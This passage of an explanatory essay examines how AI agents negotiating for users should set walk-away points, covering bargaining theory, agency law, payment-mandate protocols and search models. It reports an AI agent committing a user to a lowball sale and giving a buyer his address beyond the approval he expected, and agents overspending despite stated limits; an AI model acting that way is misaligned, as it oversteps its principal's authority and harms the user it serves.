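# When an AI agent that bargains for someone should walk away from a deal

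## What a walk-away point is, and what changes when someone else must apply it

A walk-away point is the worst set of terms a person should accept in a negotiation. A deal on those terms is worth as much to her as what she would do if the talks failed. The idea comes from the study of bargaining between people, where the person negotiating often lives with the result. It is harder to apply when someone else negotiates for her. Since the autumn of 2026, software on an ordinary person's phone has been able to do that.

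Suppose a buyer wants a used laptop. A shop sells the same model for $600 with a warranty. The used one has no warranty, which makes it worth $40 less to her. Paying $560 for it would leave her as well off as paying $600 in the shop, so $560 is her walk-away point. She asks an agent to buy her a used one, and tells it nothing about money except that her budget is $700.

The principal, or user, is the person for whom the agent bargains and who bears the result, in this case the buyer. Her agent may be a human, such as a friend or broker, or AI software. The counterpart is the seller or anyone the seller sends. The agent's mandate consists of the buyer's instructions and the limits under which the agent may commit her. Here, the mandate contains only a laptop model and the wrong number.

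### Where the $560 comes from

The shop is her outside option, the best she can do if this negotiation fails. Negotiation texts call it the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the term in *Getting to Yes* (1981). Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) set out the analysis that most later texts follow. Each side's outside option determines its reservation price, another name for the walk-away point, and the two reservation prices determine what the sides can agree on.

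The sum is short. Write *v* for what the shop's laptop is worth to her in dollars. Buying it there leaves her with *v* − 600. The used one is worth *v* − 40, so buying it at a price *p* leaves her with *v* − 40 − *p*. The two come out equal at *p* = 560, and at any other price her surplus, the gain from the deal over the outside option, is 560 − *p*. Notice that *v* has dropped out. She need not know what a laptop is worth to her, which few people could say. She needs to know what the next-best one costs and how the two differ. (This assumes that she really would go to the shop. If a laptop with a warranty were worth only $580 to her, her outside option would be to go without, and her walk-away point would be $540.)

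This calculation doesn't include her budget, which is the most she can or will spend. Her budget would be $700 whether the shop charged $600 or $650, but her walk-away point would rise from $560 to $610. She may also have a target, the price she hopes to get, say $520. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to assess the outside option, the target and the walk-away point separately, and then to estimate all three for the other side. Her target depends on her guess about how far the seller will lower the price, while her walk-away point depends on what the shop charges. An agent that treated $520 as her limit would refuse a laptop at $540 that she ought to buy.

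In the laptop case, the outside option matters from the first offer onward, because the buyer measures every offer against it. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, objects to describing it mainly as a last resort that matters only at an impasse. The outside option can also change during the talks. If the shop cuts its price to $570 that afternoon, her walk-away point falls to $530, even if she gave her agent a higher figure in the morning. Ivey Business Journal's *How no deal options can drive great deals* draws the practical lesson that moves away from the table can matter more than moves at it. An hour spent finding a cheaper shop may help her more than an hour of haggling.

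### Two sellers

Suppose the agent finds a seller who asks $650 but would accept as little as $500 if pressed. Any price between $500 and $560, the zone of possible agreement, leaves both sides better off than walking away. They have $60 of surplus to divide, and at $530 each would gain $30.

An agent that wrongly treats the $700 budget as the limit may still do well with this seller if it bargains hard enough to reach a price inside the zone. But it may also stop at $600, $50 below the asking price, and leave her $40 worse off than she would have been with the shop.

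The other seller will not go below $590, which is $30 above the buyer's walk-away point, so the zone of possible agreement is empty. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from MIT, calls this a negative bargaining range and notes that the two sides will not settle unless at least one changes its reservation point. In this no-deal case, the buyer should go to the shop.

The agent with the $700 limit cannot see this. As far as it can tell, the zone runs from $590 to $700. It brings the seller down from $680 to $590, closes the deal, and truthfully tells the buyer that it has saved her $110 of her budget. She is $30 worse off than if she had never sent it. No agent could have got a lower price, so the only way to avoid this loss was to refuse the deal.

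Researchers who test AI agents treat the ability to refuse as basic. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard set of tests, built from negotiation exercises that business schools use. The researchers screened 326 language models in stages, and one stage excluded any model that could not reliably walk away from a property sale with an empty zone of possible agreement. After all the screening and the addition of some newer models, 13 remained. But in those exercises the negotiator is told its own side's outside option, while the laptop agent is given only the $700 figure.

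Saying no is also more complicated than the example suggests, because the agent can't see the seller's limit either. A seller who says "$590 and not a dollar less" may be telling the truth or may be willing to accept $500. Sebenius distinguishes a "tactical no", a "no to re-set", which leaves room to improve the situation away from the table, and a "final no". An agent that turns down $590 and waits is using a tactical no. If the seller holds firm, the agent could look for a cheaper shop or another seller and come back. The agent needs the walk-away point to know when its no should be final.

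### When price is not the only term

Say the $590 seller offers to include a docking station, which the buyer was going to get anyway for $45. The laptop then effectively costs her $545, so she gains $15 by taking a deal she would have refused on price alone. Other terms can also make a deal worse. Say the $500 seller agrees to $550 but can't hand the laptop over for two weeks, and she would have to rent one in the meantime for $25. That deal costs her $575, which makes it a bad one even though the price is below $560.

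So when a deal covers several issues, the walk-away point is the level of value at which she is as well off as she would be with the shop's laptop. The price that corresponds to this level changes with every other term. Zhu and colleagues formalize this by treating a possible agreement ω as a list of terms, such as salary, start date and location in a job offer. Each party *i* values the list at *u*ᵢ(ω) and could secure *b*ᵢ without a deal, so its surplus is *u*ᵢ(ω) − *b*ᵢ. The zone of possible agreement is the set of all ω for which every party has a positive surplus. Some terms are deal breakers, and Zhu and colleagues assign these a value of minus infinity so that no concession elsewhere can make up for them.

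This makes the agent's job much harder. "Don't go above $560" is a complete instruction only if price is the only term that can vary. Otherwise the agent also needs to know what the docking station and the two weeks are worth to her.

### Bad deals and missed deals

An agent can fail the buyer by accepting a deal that leaves her worse off than her outside option, or by refusing one that would have left her better off. Fisher and Ury recommended judging offers against the outside option because doing so guards against both mistakes. This works for someone who knows her walk-away point. If it is $560, she can accept any lower price and refuse any higher one.

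The agent doesn't know the buyer's walk-away point. A neighbour might want the same laptop, mind the missing warranty just as much and also give her agent a budget of $700. By the time she looks, the shop charging $600 has sold out and the next one charges $690, so her walk-away point is $650. If a seller's final price is $590, accepting it would leave the original buyer $30 worse off than her outside option, while refusing it would lose the neighbour a $60 surplus. Because the two agents have identical mandates, a rule based only on the budget and the price would give both the same answer and be wrong for one of the buyers.

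The agent can be more or less strict. Suppose each of the two women meets three sellers on separate occasions, with final prices of $540, $590 and $640, and the agent applies the same fixed limit every time.

| Limit the agent applies | Prices it accepts | Total loss from bad deals | Total surplus lost in missed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $540, $590, $640 | $110 | $0 |
| $600 | $540, $590 | $30 | $10 |
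| $560 | $540 | $0 | $70 |
| $520 | none | $0 | $200 |

Further down the table, the agent makes fewer bad deals and misses more good ones. Which row is best depends on the mix of users and sellers, and on whether a dollar lost in a bad deal matters more than a dollar of forgone surplus. Reducing one error tends to increase the other only while the agent's knowledge stays the same. If it learned that one woman has a shop at $600 and the other a shop at $690, it could use a different limit for each and make neither error.

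The user can also discover a bad deal more easily than a missed one. She can compare the laptop's receipt with the shop's price, but a missed deal usually leaves no record, so she may never learn that somebody offered her the laptop at $540.

### What delegation adds

A buyer who haggles for herself may not have worked out $560 either, but she has seen the shop's price, knows how much the warranty matters to her, and can stop and think when the seller says $590. Most of this is lost when she sends an agent instead.

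By December 2026 this was an everyday situation. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse, send email and make purchases. They became available on ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In the United States they can also check out for a user, who must still approve every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Meta's Muse is mostly free, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) says it can negotiate for its users, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. Meta promises that Muse checks with the user before it buys anything or sends an email.

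Users' instructions to these agents look a lot like the laptop mandate. Keverenge describes giving a Dot "a budget and a list of must-haves" for a flat hunt. Neither is an outside option. Some tasks do supply one. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal, which would have to beat the current contract. In most purchases, the agent would have to find the alternative itself or ask the user.

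The agent may also favor closing a deal for its own reasons or its maker's. A broker on commission earns nothing when the client walks away. With AI agents, the worry is about the company behind them. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, points out that a digital butler that works well stands between its user and everything she buys, and sees a possible conflict of interest. This warning about incentives is not evidence that Muse or any other agent has steered a user into a purchase. Meta promises that Muse will not share a person's conversations with Meta's advertising systems. That promise covers her data, but it leaves open whether a company that began earning money on completed purchases would want an agent that often returns without a deal.

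An agent may also be able to commit the user to a deal before she has seen it. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, let Meta's Muse answer enquiries on Facebook Marketplace. He says Muse agreed to a lowball price and sent the buyer to his building (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb had given Muse the address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, expecting Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Robb was away, and the buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes before leaving without the keyboard. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb says Meta intends to make the permission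 prompt clearer.

Nobody has reported what Robb's walk-away point was, so the price may have been low without being a bad deal. But Robb had allowed the agent to send messages, and in a negotiation a message can be an acceptance. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check required for every purchase. A check at the moment of payment can stop a buyer's agent before any money moves, but it doesn't stop a seller's agent, which can accept an offer without paying anything. The checks on buying may also change, since Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the goal is for the agents to have more control eventually.

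### Four answers

Opinions differ on what the laptop agent should do when the seller stops at $590. One view is that the mandate is at fault, and that the user should work out her limit and state it, and the agent should keep to it. Experiments in which AI agents overspent cast some doubt on whether the agent would do so. Another view is that the agent should estimate the limit itself, from the shop's price and whatever else it can learn, and weigh the risk of a bad deal against the risk of missing a good one. A more cautious agent would ask the user before accepting the $590 offer. Some would have the agent refuse a harmful deal, or at least warn her against it, even when the terms fall within her limit.

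## First answer: the user states a limit and the agent keeps to it

On this view, the buyer should set her limit before she sends an agent to bargain. Suppose she decides that a used laptop is worth $560 to her, given that a shop sells one for $600, and tells the agent to go no higher. If the seller won't go below $590, the agent leaves. Because she has already decided, the agent does not have to find the shop, put a price on the warranty or guess how she would feel about paying $590.

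People gave instructions like this to brokers and auctioneers long before software agents existed. Agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, covers what a person who receives such instructions may do.

### What an instruction permits

American courts often draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarizes these rules. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that she wants it to act that way. A seller's assurance that the principal would surely pay $590 doesn't add to the agent's authority, because it didn't come from her.

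Under § 8.09, the agent must act only within its actual authority and must obey all her lawful instructions about the job. So an agent told to stop at $560 may not pay $561, however good the laptop is. The seller may still be able to hold her to a deal above her limit through apparent authority, if something she said or did led him to think the agent could make it. The Restatement describes agents as persons, which software is not, but its rules are still a fair account of what a principal can expect from whoever bargains for her.

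No instruction covers everything, so § 2.02 extends the agent's authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to what the principal wants. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a text for law students, gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. In another example, Paul has an agent buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller is Paul's enemy from junior high and adds a clause sending any claim over the old bullying to arbitration. The agent has authority to buy the books but not to sign that contract. A court reached the same result in 2018, in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, where a tax and estate-planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

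### Reading "my budget is $700"

The laptop buyer never mentioned $560. She said, "My budget is $700", and the agent has to decide what that allows.

Under § 2.02, the agent starts with any meaning it knows the user attaches to her words. If she said last week that she would happily pay $700 to have a laptop by Friday, the agent has authority to pay $590. If she said that $700 was all she had in the bank, she was stating the most she could pay, and the agent can't tell from that whether she would want to pay $590.

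If the agent knows of no special meaning in her words, it must read them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, any circumstances it has notice of, and its duty of loyalty to her. Suppose it has seen the shop's price of $600. A reasonable person in that position would hardly conclude that she wanted to pay $640 for a used laptop with no warranty. On that reading, the agent has no authority to pay $640, even though that is well under her budget.

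The $590 offer is harder to judge. It saves $10 on the shop's price, but whether that makes up for the missing warranty depends on how much she cares about warranties, and two sensible friends could disagree. If the agent has never seen the shop's price, the rule may allow even $640, because it counts only circumstances the agent has notice of.

Above $700, the agent should follow the limit she stated, even if paying more would serve her interests. Suppose the shops have nearly sold out and the cheapest laptop left costs $800. A used one at $710 would then leave her $50 better off, and she would probably be delighted to have it. But $710 is over the only figure she gave the agent, so it should ask her before agreeing.

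Under agency law, "my budget is $700" does more to forbid spending above $700 than to authorize any deal below it. An agent that knows of a better alternative can't defend a bad deal just by saying the price was under budget.

### Why state a number

If the buyer says "no more than $560 for a used one", the agent has little left to interpret. Anyone can later compare the agreed price with her limit to see whether the agent obeyed. To check whether an agent made a sensible estimate of her limit, someone would have to reconstruct what it knew, what it should have looked up and what she would have wanted.

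A stated limit also leaves the choice with her. She may have reasons for stopping at $560 that she would rather not explain to the agent, or that she couldn't explain. If the agent paid $590 because it judged this to be good value, it would be substituting its judgment for hers about her own money.

A stated limit also makes it clearer who is to blame for a bad deal. If the user set a limit of $560 for a laptop and the agent paid $590, the agent is at fault. If the agent paid $555 but the user had overlooked another shop selling the laptop with a warranty for $580, the user set the wrong limit. When the agent estimates the limit instead, the user can say that the agent should have known better, and the agent's maker can say that the user should have told it more.

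Software can also enforce a limit after a seller has persuaded the agent to exceed it. If the limit is $560 and a seller convinces the agent that $590 is fair, a separate program that compares the two numbers can still block the purchase. The comparison has to happen outside the language model, because a limit in the model's instructions is only one part of the text that influences its decision, and AI agents have sometimes overspent despite having one. Payment companies have begun to build these outside checks.

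### Limits in a payment protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. In the first version, a user who would be absent at the time of purchase signed an "intent mandate" describing what she wanted. A user who was present signed a "cart mandate" listing the exact goods and price.

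Google has since released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now describes a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which is for shopping through agents, supports these mandates as an extension.

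The documentation uses a purchase of gold sneakers as an example. AP2's *Payment Mandate* covers the payment side of the same purchase, and together they show how the software represents the user's limits.

| Part of the mandate | In the sneaker example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of a named sneaker, women's size 9 | Product and quantity in the final checkout |
| Seller | One named shop | The shop that issues the checkout and gets the money |
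| Price cap | $200 | The amount to pay, here $199 |
| Expiry | One hour after the mandate's creation | The time of purchase |
| Agent's key | A code that identifies this agent | Whether the same agent signed the purchase |
| User's presence | Not needed, because the mandate is open | Whose signature is on the closed mandate |

The older intent mandate handled the last of these with a setting. In Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a code library for that version, a yes-or-no field determines whether the agent may buy without further approval once all the conditions hold. In version 0.2, whether the agent may do so depends on which mandates the user signs. If she signs the closed mandates herself, she sees the final price and goods before she pays. If she signs open ones, the agent later signs the closed ones for her, and the other parties check them against her limits.

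AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop and the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, to check the user's limits in deterministic code, ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. It expects the shopping agent to run on a language model and treats it as a potential attacker. The shop checks the goods, and the wallet checks the price cap before releasing the card details. If the sneaker agent tried to pay $201, which is over the cap, the wallet would return an error.

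Who sees the user's limit also matters for bargaining. A seller who knows that a buyer will pay $560 has little reason to accept $520. In an example from the first version of AP2, a shopper wants a sold-out jacket in green and will pay up to 20% more for it. Her agent puts this in a signed mandate, the shop's agent reads it, and the shop replies with a higher price. This may be a good way to get the jacket, but it reveals her limit before bargaining starts. In version 0.2, the price cap is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor rather than to the shop. A shop that acts as its own processor could still see the cap, but only after it had fixed the price for that sale.

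Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, argues that banks, regulators and anyone settling a dispute will need to know what the user authorized and whether the purchase stayed within it. Signed mandates can show both. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, makes a similar case for verifiable limits in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Both men work for the body developing the standard, but the need they describe is real. According to the first version's guide to disputes, if an agent goes over budget while the user is away, comparing the signed mandate with the purchase would reveal the breach. If the user approved the wrong item herself, her signature would show that she did.

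The signature may not be the user's own, though, because the protocol allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key once the user has consented on an approved screen. The record is then only as reliable as the company's claim that she consented.

### Limits in procurement

A large firm can state its limits more easily than the laptop buyer because it knows what it paid last year and what rival suppliers charge. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail-spend" contracts, which are small purchases rarely worth a human buyer's time. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators, that the contracts are binding, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give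 the software.

One way to limit the agent is to set a price range for each item. Suppose a retailer paid $4.00 for a shelf bracket last year and another supplier now offers the same one at $4.20. The agent might open at $3.60, settle anywhere up to $4.20, and refer anything higher to a human buyer. The top of that range is a real walk-away point because the retailer can buy the bracket from the other supplier at that price. The retailer can set this limit once and use it in hundreds of negotiations, but a mistake in it will affect all of them.

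Liang and Xu deliberately left such controls out to see how language models bargain without them. In 9,840 negotiations, one model acting as the buyer and another as the seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The prompts gave them the formulas for their profit. Even so, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check for firms that use the weaker models.

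A check of that kind is more useful than a price cap. A firm may profit from paying $10,000 for 2,000 units but lose heavily if it pays that much for 500, so a cap on the payment alone would miss some bad contracts and block some good ones. But a check that blocks only losses would still allow profitable deals that are worse than the firm's alternative. If another supplier's offer would earn the firm $300, the firm's walk-away point is a profit of $300, and the check should block anything lower.

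### A signed document

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has considered something closer to a traditional mandate. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that the company has consulted law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to a person close to the company, one idea was to have the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment, and nothing in the report suggests that it has decided to adopt the idea.

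A document in ordinary language could include instructions that don't fit into a payment mandate, such as "don't buy a used one unless it's clearly better value than the shop's". But somebody has to interpret "clearly", which is the same problem the agent had with "my budget is $700". A wallet can check a cap of $560 in a fraction of a second, but it couldn't check that instruction.

Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers have suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client. A signature wouldn't establish this, since the user may sign a rule that the agent reads differently. AP2 partly addresses this by having the agent repeat back what it thinks it should buy before the user approves an unattended purchase. The user could then see if the agent had the wrong laptop in mind, but this check wouldn't catch a mistaken $700 limit that she had given the agent herself.

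### Where a fixed number goes wrong

Suppose she does sign a mandate with a cap of $700. The agent pays $590, the wallet confirms that the price is under the cap, and the records show that she authorized the purchase. She is still $30 worse off than if she had gone to the shop. The defenders of stated limits promised that blame would be clear, and under this mandate it clearly falls on her.

Something similar happens with human agents. *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, from a business law textbook, describes a company whose accountant took its money by writing checks. The company sued its bank for negligence and lost, because each check was within the monetary limits on the signature cards on file at the bank. The bank could use those limits to decide which checks were safe to pay, but not to judge whether a payment benefited the company.

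A defender would reply that the buyer stated the wrong number, and that the agent should have asked for the right one. Asking "At what price would you rather buy it from the shop?" instead of "What's your budget?" prompts her to think about the shop, and may get an answer near $560 rather than $700. This is an easy improvement, but it relies on her knowing what the shop charges.

Even a correct limit goes out of date when the shop's price changes. If the shop cuts its price to $570, an agent that keeps to her signed limit of $560 and pays $550 leaves her $20 worse off. If the shop sells out and the next shop charges $690, the same limit makes the agent refuse a $590 laptop that would have saved her $60.

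Agency law helps with only one of these mistakes. Under § 3.09, as the American Law Institute states it, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. An agent that sees the shop's price cut may therefore have no authority to pay $550, despite what she signed that morning. But § 3.09 only takes authority away, so it doesn't let the agent pay $590 when the shop sells out. A payment mandate doesn't help in either case, because the wallet checks the amount only against the cap, not against the shop's price.

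A price cap also leaves out the other terms of a deal. A $560 cap rules out the $590 laptop with the docking station, which was a good deal for her, and allows the $550 laptop with the two-week wait, which was a bad one.

Version 0.2 of AP2 has the same gap. Its two ready-made limits on a checkout cover which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy. The sneaker checkout includes 30-day returns and standard shipping, but the user's mandate has no limit on either. The item limit can also block a bonus, because everything in the checkout has to match something on the user's list. Even a free docking station, if added as a separate item, would make the whole purchase fail. The older intent mandate could at least include conditions such as whether the purchase was refundable.

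### Limits that move

She could state her limit as a rule instead of a number: "Pay at least $40 less than the cheapest of these three shops that has it in stock, and never more than $700." If that shop charges $600, her limit is $560, and it changes with the shops' prices. The neighbour minds the missing warranty just as much, so the same rule would give each of them the right limit.

This is probably the best reply that supporters of stated limits have, because it keeps the comparison checkable while letting the outside option change. It still needs the $40, which only she can supply. Somebody also has to read the shops' prices correctly, and if the agent does it, the check is no longer independent of the agent. A cheap listing that isn't really in stock would lower the limit and lose her a good deal. AP2 has no ready-made limit of this kind, but developers can add one if they define the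 data and the exact method of checking. The wallet would then need a reliable shop price.

Most people won't write a rule for every purchase, but they might set one for a whole category, such as "used electronics: no more than 90% of the shop price". This is cruder than a rule for each purchase, but it can work better than any single dollar limit. When the two women each met three sellers, the best fixed limit, $600, cost them a total of $40 in bad and missed deals. Under the 90% rule, the buyer's limit is $540 and the neighbour's is $621. The only loss is the $10 the neighbour would have gained from the $640 laptop, which her agent refuses. The rule does well here because 10% of the price happens to be close to what both women think a warranty is worth. If a user didn't care about warranties, an agent following the rule would turn down a lot of good laptops.

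Expiry dates deal with stale limits more bluntly. AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task. The sneaker mandate lasts an hour. If the laptop buyer had signed a one-hour mandate in the morning, it would have expired before the shop cut its price that afternoon. She would have had to sign a new one, and might have checked the shop's price first.

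But some errands take much longer than an hour. One of the protocol's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take months. By then the user may have found another pair for $80. With a short expiry, the instruction could lapse before the price drops, while a long one leaves time for her outside option to change. For such an errand, she is better off with a limit tied to other shops' prices, as long as she can trust whoever reads them.

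## Second answer: the agent estimates the limit and weighs the two errors

An agent that knows only the laptop buyer's $700 budget could estimate her walk-away point from what it can find out, such as the shop's price and what people usually pay for a warranty. It would then compare the likely harm to her from accepting a bad deal with the likely harm from missing a good one.

The best argument for this approach is that the agent can't avoid guessing. If a seller stops at $590, either accepting or refusing may cost the buyer money. An agent that accepts because $590 is below her $700 budget assumes that her walk-away point is above $590 without estimating how likely that is. Her budget still matters, because the agent may not pay more than that, whatever it estimates.

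### From a guess to a cut-off

Suppose the agent has found the shop's laptop at $600. It doesn't know how much the buyer minds going without a warranty, or whether the shop would charge her for delivery. It estimates that her walk-away point is between $500 and $620, and treats every figure in that range as equally likely. The true figure is $560, which happens to be the midpoint.

If her walk-away point is *r* and the seller's final price is *p*, accepting leaves her better off by *r* − *p*, which is negative if the deal is bad. The average value of *r* is $560, so accepting is worth $560 − *p* on average. A risk-neutral agent, which judges a deal only by its average result in dollars, should accept any price below $560. It should refuse $590 because the deal would cost her $30 on average, even though there is a one-in-four chance that her walk-away point is higher than $590.

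This rule treats losing a dollar in a bad deal as no worse than missing a dollar of surplus, but she may disagree. Let λ (lambda) be the number of missed dollars that matter as much to her as one lost dollar. If λ is 4, losing $10 is as bad as missing a $40 gain.

To find the new cut-off, call the bottom of the range *a* and the top *b*. If the agent accepts, the deal is bad whenever *r* lies between *a* and *p*. The chance of that is (*p* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), and the average loss when it happens is (*p* − *a*)/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of (*p* − *a*)²/2(*b* − *a*). By the same reasoning, refusing has an expected cost of (*b* − *p*)²/2(*b* − *a*) in missed surplus. The agent should accept if the loss, weighted by λ, is the smaller of the two:

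λ(*p* − *a*)² < (*b* − *p*)²

Taking square roots and solving for *p* gives the highest price it should accept:

*p*\* = (*b* + √λ·*a*)/(1 + √λ)

With λ = 1 this is $560, as before. With λ = 4 it is (620 + 2 × 500)/3, or $540, and with λ = 9 it is $530.

If the offer is $550, accepting it carries an expected loss of $10.42 and refusing it carries an expected missed gain of $20.42, so the risk-neutral agent accepts. If λ is 4, the expected loss counts as $41.67 and the agent refuses.

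At the cut-off, the chance that the deal is bad is 1/(1 + √λ). Even with λ = 9, the agent will take some deals that have nearly a one-in-four chance of leaving her worse off. Lowering that chance to one in ten would require λ = 81, and the agent would then refuse anything above $512.

The next table shows what this caution costs on average across all negotiations, including those that end without a deal. It assumes that sellers' final prices are also spread evenly between $500 and $620.

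| λ | Highest price accepted | Chance that a deal at that price is bad | Average loss from bad deals | Average surplus missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $560 | 1 in 2 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 4 | $540 | 1 in 3 | $0.74 | $5.93 |
| 9 | $530 | 1 in 4 | $0.31 | $8.44 |

Raising λ from 1 to 4 costs the buyer about $2 of surplus for each dollar of loss it prevents, and raising it from 4 to 9 costs her about $6 for each further dollar.

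### Who should choose λ

The agent can improve its range by looking at more shops, but it can't learn λ that way, because λ depends on how the buyer feels about losing money. Someone who has an agent make hundreds of small purchases might want a λ close to 1, since no single mistake matters much and she will end up with the average. Someone who would have to skip a bill to cover a $30 mistake has good reason to set λ higher.

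If she doesn't choose λ, the agent's maker will, perhaps without writing down a number. The maker's interests differ from hers. Bad deals are easier to notice than missed ones, so a maker worried about complaints would prefer a high λ. A maker that earned money on completed purchases would prefer one below 1. With λ = ¼, the agent would pay up to $580 for the laptop. It would be hard to tell from the receipt alone whether the agent had overestimated her limit or given too little weight to her losses.

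Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, advise people who build or deploy negotiating agents to check both how much surplus an agent gains and whether its strategy reflects the user's tolerance for risk. For the second check, somebody has to find out what that tolerance is.

She is unlikely to have a view on λ itself, but she could answer a question like "Suppose a deal is as likely to lose you $20 as to gain you something. How big would the gain have to be before you'd take it?" If she says $80, λ is 4. The maker would still need a default for people who skip the question, and should tell them what it is. She might also want a stricter setting for a car than for household goods.

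### Other sellers

So far the agent has had to choose between one seller and the shop. If other people are selling the same laptop, the agent may do better to refuse a good offer and look for a better one.

Economists have worked out how long a job seeker should keep looking. In the simplest model in McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970), a worker gets one wage offer per period and pays a fixed cost for each period of searching. She should turn down everything below a critical wage and take the first offer that reaches it. At the critical wage, the expected gain from waiting for one more offer equals the cost of waiting.

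The same calculation works for prices. Suppose other sellers' prices are spread evenly between $500 and $600, for laptops just as good as this one, and each new approach costs the buyer $5 in time and trouble. If she already has an offer at a price *R*, the next seller will beat it with probability (*R* − 500)/100, and by (*R* − 500)/2 on average. The expected saving from one more approach is therefore (*R* − 500)²/200. Setting this equal to the cost gives:

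(*R* − 500)²/200 = 5

So (*R* − 500)² is 1,000, and *R* is about $532. The agent should refuse an offer of $550, even though it is $10 less than the shop's price, because one more approach would save $12.50 on average and costs only $5.

The $532 limit is still a walk-away point in the usual sense, but the outside option is now buying from another seller, which is better than buying from the shop. An agent that holds out for $532 or less will approach about three sellers on average, at a cost of $16, and then pay about $516. Getting a laptop from someone else therefore costs her $532 in total.

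An agent that can rely on other sellers also needs to know less about her. Every used laptop lacks a warranty, so how much she values a warranty doesn't affect the choice between used laptops. It matters only if she values a warranty so much that her walk-away point, measured against the shop, is below $532. In that case the agent should use the lower figure.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of approaching a seller. At $1, *R* falls to $514 and the agent should expect to try about seven sellers. Above $18, looking further isn't worth it, and the agent should take anything under $560. Software can write to a seller for almost nothing, so most of the cost probably comes from the buyer's wait for a laptop. If she isn't in a hurry, her agent should be pickier than she would be haggling for herself.

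There may also be only a few other sellers. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) deals with a fixed number of remaining offers, where an offer is gone once the agent refuses it. The method works backwards from the last offer. If one seller is left after this one, the buyer will pay $5 to approach that seller and then take the better of that seller's price and the shop. This costs her the equivalent of $547 on average, so $547 is the cut-off now. The cut-off is $541 with two sellers left and $538 with three, and it falls towards $532 as the number grows.

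Sellers may differ in other ways too. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), a searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with different possible rewards and a different fee for opening it. One application is looking for the lowest price among different stores. Pandora should give each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

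This can mean checking the option with the lower average value first. Say a refurbisher will definitely sell the buyer a laptop that leaves her $40 better off than the shop would, and arranging the sale costs $5. An estate sale has a one-in-five chance of having one that would leave her $150 better off, and checking costs $10. After costs, the refurbisher is worth $35 and the estate sale $20 on average. The agent should still check the estate sale first. If it finds the bargain there, it can skip the refurbisher, and if it doesn't, the refurbisher is still available. Weitzman's formula gives the estate sale a reservation price of $100 and the refurbisher $35.

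Weitzman lists several things the model leaves out, and most of them occur in haggling. Pandora isn't averse to risk, and she can always go back to an earlier find, whereas a seller may have since sold the laptop to someone else. She also learns nothing about one box from opening another, but an agent that has just received four high quotes should expect the next one to be high too.

### When a low price is bad news

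The search rule also assumed that the laptops were equally good. In practice the seller often knows something about the laptop that the agent doesn't, and this changes what an offer is worth.

Suppose half the used laptops on sale are sound and worth $560 to the buyer. The other half have a failing battery that costs $100 to replace, so they are worth $460. She can't tell them apart from the photos. On average a used laptop is worth $510 to her, so an offer of $500 seems to leave her $10 better off.

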